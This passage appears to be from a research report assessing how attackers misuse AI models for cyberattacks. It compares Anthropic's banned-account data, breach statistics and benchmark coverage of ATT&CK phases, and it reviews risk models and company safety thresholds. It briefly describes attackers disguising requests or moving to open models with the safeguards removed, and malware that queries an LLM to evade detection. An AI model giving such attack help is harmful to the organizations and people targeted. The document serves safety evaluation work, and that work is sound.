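Verizon collects data on security incidents from almost a hundred organizations, so it could compare what attackers ask AI for with how real breaches begin. In Anthropic's data, phishing accounts for 44 percent of the 837 observations of initial-access techniques, and exploiting software flaws for 32 percent. In Verizon's breach data, exploiting software flaws has become the most common way breaches begin, at 31 percent, while abuse of stolen credentials has fallen to 13 percent.

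The share of breaches that begin with phishing has barely changed in recent years, although attackers often use AI to write phishing messages. Verizon thinks AI may not be making these messages more successful against organizations. It may help inexperienced groups write competent English without leading to more break-ins, or help criminals defraud individuals, whom Verizon doesn't study.

The comparison is limited because phishing breaches could rise in number while remaining a constant share of the total. Verizon's latest breaches also run from November 2024 to October 2025, while its data from Anthropic covers March 2025 to February 2026, so an increase caused by AI in the winter of 2025–26 would appear only in the next annual report. The rise in exploitation is consistent with AI helping attackers write exploits, but Verizon doesn't show that AI caused it.

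Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods. MITRE lists known malware and hacking tools along with the techniques each one uses, so Verizon counted how many of these programs use each technique in Anthropic's data. The median was 55. Less than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one program or none. Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers carry out familiar techniques faster and on a larger scale, and that defenders don't yet need to rethink their methods.

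This measure suits techniques that malware performs, but a list of malware is a poor guide to how often attackers research a company's staff or prepare a false identity. The measure also could not reveal an entirely new technique, because Anthropic had already fitted every action into an existing ATT&CK category. Verizon acknowledges this and uses "rare" only for techniques that ATT&CK already lists.

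Familiar techniques can do more harm if more people can use them. Verizon makes this point about organizations that can't afford good security, which may fall further behind even if attackers invent nothing new. AI can therefore increase the risk from a phase of an attack by making it cheaper or easier, even if it doesn't enable anything that skilled attackers couldn't already do.

### Later reports and activity that Anthropic can't see

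Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), from September, makes a broader claim than the June study, stating that AI has improved attackers' abilities in every layer of an operation, including reconnaissance, tool development, exploitation and data processing. Its cases include a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys, several criminals seeking money, and a state espionage operator. Each kept up a campaign against multiple victims, which Anthropic says would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

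These cases are better evidence than the June study of what a determined attacker can do with AI across a whole operation, but not of what most attackers do, since a company picks cases for such a report partly because they are striking. The claim that AI helps in every layer is compatible with the low share for lateral movement in June, since a few attackers can use AI for everything while most use it for malware. Counting attackers by account can also mislead, because activity using the stolen access keys could appear under another customer's name, and one person can hold several accounts.

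Mandiant, Google's security firm, sees attacks from the victim's side. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025 and also cites Google's intelligence on attackers' use of AI. The report highlights highly personalized attempts to trick people, as well as malware that queries a language model while running in order to avoid detection. The personalized messages require some research on the victim, so they support the view that attackers use AI for reconnaissance on people. But they are examples without percentages, so they can't fill the gap in Anthropic's figures.

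Someone investigating a victim's network can find malware but usually can't tell how an attacker prepared it or which model helped. Anthropic, by contrast, can read a request for malware but may never learn whether anyone used the program. It also can't see work that attackers did by hand or with another company's model. If an account has no reconnaissance label, its owner may still have researched the target with a search engine, bought a list of employees or used a different chatbot.

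Anthropic's safeguards will also affect later data. The company has begun blocking some requests on its most capable models, including ransomware development and large-scale data theft, and now sends other high-risk work through a program for verified defenders. If malware requests fall after such a change, attackers may have lost interest, learned to disguise their requests or gone elsewhere.

Cardiet and colleagues expect some attackers to leave Claude and run openly available models on their own machines with the safeguards removed. No provider would then have a record of what they asked. Cardiet and colleagues work for Vectra, which sells tools for detecting intruders inside networks, and they use this prediction to argue for such tools, but their point about the data doesn't depend on that argument. The attackers most worried about being watched have the strongest reason to leave, so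 Anthropic's records could become less representative even if it gets better at finding misuse.

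## Which gaps matter: attacker time, frequency of misuse and risk

Coverage shares measure only how much testing each phase gets. How much a phase should get can be judged in at least three ways: how often attackers use AI for it, how much of their time it takes, and how strongly it is associated with dangerous activity. For lateral movement, these measures conflict.

### Coverage compared with misuse

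The benchmark audit by Missotten and colleagues and the study of banned accounts by Guru and colleagues both use the 14 older ATT&CK tactics and include shares of labels. The table compares these shares for the five tactics where that is possible. The averages and ratios are this report's own calculations.

| ATT&CK tactic | Average share of benchmark labels (%) | Share of Anthropic's observations (%) | Benchmark share ÷ misuse share |
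|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | 5.7 | 0.7 | 8.1 |
| Privilege escalation | 12.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Exfiltration | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Defense evasion | 7.8 | More than 8.7 | Less than 0.9 |
| Impact | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

Guru and colleagues report that the share for defense evasion is larger than the other four shares combined, which add up to 8.7 percent, but they don't give an exact figure.

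Benchmarks test lateral movement about eight times as much as its share of misuse warrants, and privilege escalation five times as much. Their coverage of exfiltration and impact is close to those phases' share of misuse, and a few more or fewer labels could account for the difference.

The two kinds of share aren't perfectly comparable because a benchmark label usually records that a task involves a tactic, while an observation seems to record that an account used a particular technique. A tactic that ATT&CK divides into many techniques can therefore have more observations. Defense evasion, for example, has 64 techniques across the Enterprise and mobile catalogues, and the banned accounts used 32 of them.

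Resource development is missing from the table because Guru and colleagues report its main technique, developing capabilities, only as a share of accounts. That share is 69 percent, while resource development averages 1.0 percent of benchmark labels. The difference between these figures doesn't measure a gap, because one is a share of accounts and the other is a share of labels. If ten accounts each used ten techniques, one of which was writing malware, 100 percent of the accounts would develop capabilities, but that technique would make up only 10 percent of the observations.

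A rough comparison is still possible, because each of the 574 accounts that developed capabilities must have at least one observation of that technique. The technique therefore makes up at least 574 of the 13,873 observations, or 4.1 percent, and other resource development techniques, such as renting servers, can only add to this. Benchmarks thus give resource development at most about a quarter of the testing that its frequency of misuse would justify. Like the 69 percent, this is mainly evidence about malware.

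Frequency of misuse is a questionable guide to what testers should measure, because attackers tend to ask for help with tasks that models already do well. Few accounts used Claude for lateral movement in 2025, possibly because it wasn't yet much help with that. A safety test should give warning before a kind of misuse becomes common, so testers who chose tasks to match current misuse would notice a new ability late.

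### Attacker time

Missotten and colleagues argue for more testing of lateral movement based on an estimate that it takes up about 80 percent of attackers' time. Its average share of benchmark coverage, 5.7 percent, would have to rise fourteenfold to match that.

The 80 percent figure comes from a 2016 white paper by the security vendor Smokescreen. The paper is no longer available at its original address, so it is hard to check which attackers Smokescreen studied or how it measured their time. It is also unclear whether "lateral movement" included exploring the network and stealing passwords, which ATT&CK treats as separate tactics.

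Missotten and colleagues also cite two newer figures from Mandiant. In 2023, attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw after its patch was released. In 2024, the median intruder went undetected for 11 days. The first figure is a delay and the second includes any time an intruder spends waiting, so neither measures hours of work. The median time undetected was 205 days in 2014, so the Smokescreen estimate probably describes intruders who had much longer to move around a network.

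Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, list the steps they think take ransomware groups the most time: deciding from public information whether a vulnerable company is worth attacking; gaining permissions, moving through the network and finding backups by hand; deploying the software that encrypts files; and negotiating the ransom. But cybersecurity experts who took part in the same study said that finding flaws and writing exploits takes the most time. If the list is right, hacking benchmarks barely test two of the slowest steps, choosing the victim and negotiating.

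Lateral movement averages about 6 percent of benchmark labels, so benchmarks underrepresent it as long as it takes more than that share of attackers' time. The 80 percent figure could therefore be far too high and the gap would still exist, though its size is unknown.

### Risk scores

Lateral movement is the strongest marker of an account that ranks high on Anthropic's risk score, which is another reason to test it more. However, the score can't show that AI help with lateral movement causes more harm.

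Resource development can still be important even though it doesn't distinguish high-scoring accounts from low-scoring ones. A phase that nearly every attacker has to go through can't separate the dangerous attackers from the rest, even if every attack depends on it.

### The case against testing preparation

A phase can be neglected in tests and common in misuse without being a bottleneck. If attackers already manage it easily, a model that does it better may not lead to more successful attacks. Murray and colleagues' risk model is the strongest support for this objection.

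The model, from the research organization SaferAI and others, covers nine attack scenarios. They range from an amateur sending phishing emails to a leading state stealing military designs. For each scenario, it estimates the expected loss per year:

expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divide it into ATT&CK tactics, assume that the attacker must succeed at all of them, and multiply their probabilities. The table shows the estimates for one scenario, in which a group of about ten criminals without useful AI uses ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how many times higher the overall chance of success would be if AI made that one step certain to succeed.

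| Step | Most likely chance of success (%) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100 | 1.0 times |
| Resource development | 100 | 1.0 times |
| Initial access | 60 | 1.7 times |
| Execution | 50 | 2.0 times |
| Privilege escalation | 70 | 1.4 times |
| Discovery | 85 | 1.2 times |
| Lateral movement | 65 | 1.5 times |
| Collection | 90 | 1.1 times |
| Command and control | 90 | 1.1 times |
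| Exfiltration | 85 | 1.2 times |
| Impact: encrypting the files | 80 | 1.3 times |
| Impact: getting the victim to pay | 30 | 3.3 times |

Reconnaissance and resource development can't contribute anything here, because they already succeed every time. Murray and colleagues explain that a small company can't stop outsiders from scanning its public systems or prevent an attacker from buying malware or renting a server. Ransomware groups can also get much of what they need ready-made, including the ransomware itself and a site for publishing stolen data. The researchers estimate that a group spends a few thousand dollars a month on hardware and software, too little to limit how many attacks it makes.

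The experts in the study raised another obstacle that AI doesn't remove, which is that a group has to be accepted by an established ransomware operation before working with it. One such operation, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. A test of whether a model can write ransomware or set up a server would not measure this obstacle.

The objection is strong for this kind of crime but doesn't apply to every attack. Murray and colleagues set the chance of success for the two early tactics at 100 percent only in some scenarios. They do this partly because one round of research and preparation can serve a phishing campaign against thousands of people, while most other steps concern a single victim. No attack begins if the preparation fails, so the researchers leave that failure out of the chance of success per attempt.

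Their results can't show that preparation is unimportant, because they assumed this in advance. They report that AI helps most with execution, impact and initial access. But in the ransomware scenario, they didn't ask experts how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time. This excluded six of the twelve steps in the table, including both early ones.

### How cheaper preparation can raise risk

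The chance of success per attempt is only one of the four factors in the model. Easier preparation could let each group attack more often and new groups start attacking. Murray and colleagues account for this by assuming that an attacker who can't complete the preparation makes fewer attempts.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 100 groups each have 200 working days a year, and an attempt takes ten days, six of them for preparation. Each group then makes 20 attempts a year. If 5 percent of attempts succeed, the groups carry out 100 successful attacks a year in total.

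| Invented case | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success (%) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| AI makes exploitation more reliable | 100 | 20 | 7.5 | 150 |
| AI cuts preparation from six days to two | 100 | 33.3 | 5 | 167 |
| The same, and 50 new groups enter | 150 | 33.3 | 5 | 250 |

In the last two cases, AI doesn't raise any attempt's chance of success, yet the number of successful attacks rises more than it does with better exploitation. This result depends on time limiting how many attempts the groups make. If they stay at 20 attempts for some other reason and no new groups enter, AI that speeds up preparation adds no successful attacks.

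Murray and colleagues give reasons to expect such limits. They calculate that the ransomware group in their scenario has enough working hours for about six attempts a week, but they halve this because ten people would struggle to coordinate that many. Some of their experts also doubted that groups would want to attack much more often, since that could attract attention. The number of attempts per attacker is not the largest source of added risk in any of the nine scenarios.

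The explanations for that result partly support testing resource development. One reason given for the small rise in attempts is the risk of being caught by the police, and another is a lack of infrastructure. If attackers lack infrastructure, a model that can set it up would remove a limit on the number of attacks. Such a shortage seems to conflict with the estimate that hardware and software are cheap, but paying for a server is easier than running many without being shut down.

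Better preparation can also make later steps more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues give the example of criminals who steal passwords through phishing and sell them. Good research helps the criminals choose an industry and a believable story, and good malware is more likely to get past antivirus software. The model counts these gains under later tactics, which is reasonable for estimating total risk, but a gain recorded under execution may come from better malware.

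The case for testing the early phases is therefore stronger when attackers depend on research or lack equipment than when they can buy what they need. Researchers could help determine which situation applies by measuring how much time and money a model saves in preparation, as Google proposes in its bottleneck method, instead of whether the preparation succeeds.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

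Missing phases matter more when researchers use benchmark scores to estimate risk. Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real flaws from programs that pay outsiders to find them. The researchers used its hardest type of task, in which the model has to detect a flaw.

They convert a score into a probability in four steps:

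1. They rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, they use the time the fastest human team needed. For BountyBench, they combine several rankings made by a language model.
2. They convert a model's results into a single level, which is the hardest task they assume it can solve.
3. They ask experts how likely an attacker is to complete each step of the attack with an AI that can solve that task and all easier ones.
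4. They multiply the estimates for the steps and combine them with estimates for the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. They use thousands of random draws to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result.

In the paper's notation, the chance of completing step *i* is P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B), where sᵢ₋₁ means that the previous step succeeded and B is the model's level on the benchmark. The overall chance of success is the product of these terms.

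The second step loses a lot of information. In BountyBench, OpenAI's o3 solved five tasks, which Murray and colleagues had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. They add these ranks to get 113, then count up from the easiest task for as long as the running total of ranks stays at or below 113. The first 14 tasks add up to 105, so they treat the model as able to solve all 14. The model had solved only two of those, and the level leaves out the three harder tasks it solved. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

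The third step requires experts to judge skills that the benchmark doesn't test. In the ransomware scenario, they estimated how much an AI that can solve certain Cybench puzzles would help get a victim to pay. Many found it hard to generalize from the benchmark to this step. Some thought a model good at technical work would probably also be persuasive, but others thought newer training methods had weakened that link.

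The amateur phishing scenario has the same problem. Of the nine scenarios, it shows the largest estimated increase in risk with the AI models available in 2025. The reasons given are that AI can write personalized emails and collect information about the recipients. The estimate relies on scores from two benchmarks that don't measure these abilities, and Murray and colleagues list the lack of social-engineering benchmarks as a limitation.

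Human experts made the estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented security specialists, and one human expert reviewed the answers. To check this approach, they compared the model's estimates for the ransomware scenario with the human experts' estimates. The model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The humans disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities.

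The argument for testing the early phases depends largely on the number of attackers and attempts, which are among the study's least reliable estimates. For the ransomware scenario as a whole, the human experts' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times the AI's. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The conversion also leaves out planning. The researchers note that AI could help attackers plan an operation or choose the next step, which might enable more people to attack or lead attackers to make more attempts. They think BountyBench's multi-step tasks require some planning, but suggest that later work use benchmarks designed for it.

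### What companies' safety thresholds require

AI companies use scores more directly than Murray and colleagues do. The companies' safety frameworks set thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs further checks or stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how the Forum's member companies set and test these thresholds for hacking.

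The report recommends that companies start with a threat model, an account of who might misuse an AI model and how this could cause harm. The threat model should:

- lay out the steps of an attack, using frameworks such as the kill chain or ATT&CK
- state which tools, skills and resources the attacker is assumed to have
- describe specific scenarios, including the attacker, the methods and the likely damage
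- identify the bottlenecks where help from AI would make a real difference
- change as new evidence of misuse appears

The report notes that bottlenecks can occur at any stage of the kill chain. A company that follows this advice has to consider testing the early stages as well as exploitation, even if it then concludes, as Murray and colleagues do for some attacks, that those stages rarely stop attackers.

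The report is less firm about linking the threat model to tests, suggesting only that companies "consider" doing so. Its example of such a test is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in existing software. That is relevant to some technical skills attackers need, but it doesn't test any phase of an attack. A company could therefore write a threat model that covers every phase and still support it with scores that cover few of them.

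The table shows four companies' thresholds as the Forum listed them in February 2026. The last column is an inference about which phases a company would need evidence on.

| Company | What the model would have to do | Phases that need evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | Mainly exploitation |
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for instance with new exploits, complex malware or intrusions that are hard to detect | Resource development, exploitation, stealth and work inside a network |
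| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Any phase that limits such attacks |
| Meta, first threshold | Break into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help | All phases of an intrusion |
| Meta, second threshold | Find and reliably exploit critical new flaws in well-secured, popular software before defenders can fix them | Exploitation |
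| Meta, third threshold | Cause widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams | Research on people, false identities and persuasion |

Existing benchmarks fit Amazon's threshold and Meta's second one fairly well, but they are of little use for Meta's third because they hardly test the research and deception that fraud requires. Testers would need to combine several kinds of evidence for Anthropic's threshold, since a model might write complex malware but be easy to detect inside a network.

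According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frameworks share two concerns: AI that greatly helps people with little expertise, and AI that carries out whole attacks by itself. It describes the second kind as a system capable of "planning, executing, and adapting attacks without guidance". Whether a cyber range with active defenders can test for this depends on what counts as guidance. The range would be a reasonable test if a person may still name the target and the goal. If the model has to work out whom to attack from a broad aim such as making money, the range would leave out that first step.

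Companies would need uplift studies to measure how much a model helps people with little expertise. Leaving preparation phases out of benchmarks could matter more for beginners than for an experienced group, because a beginner may not know where to buy malware or how to keep a server running. A model that only explained these things might score zero on a hacking benchmark and still make an attack possible.

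The report also leaves open how to treat help spread across many beginners, as opposed to help that lets one attacker do great damage. In the invented example above, easier preparation and new groups raised successful attacks from 100 to 250 a year, while the chance of success per attempt stayed at 5 percent. A company that measured only that chance would have found no increase in risk.
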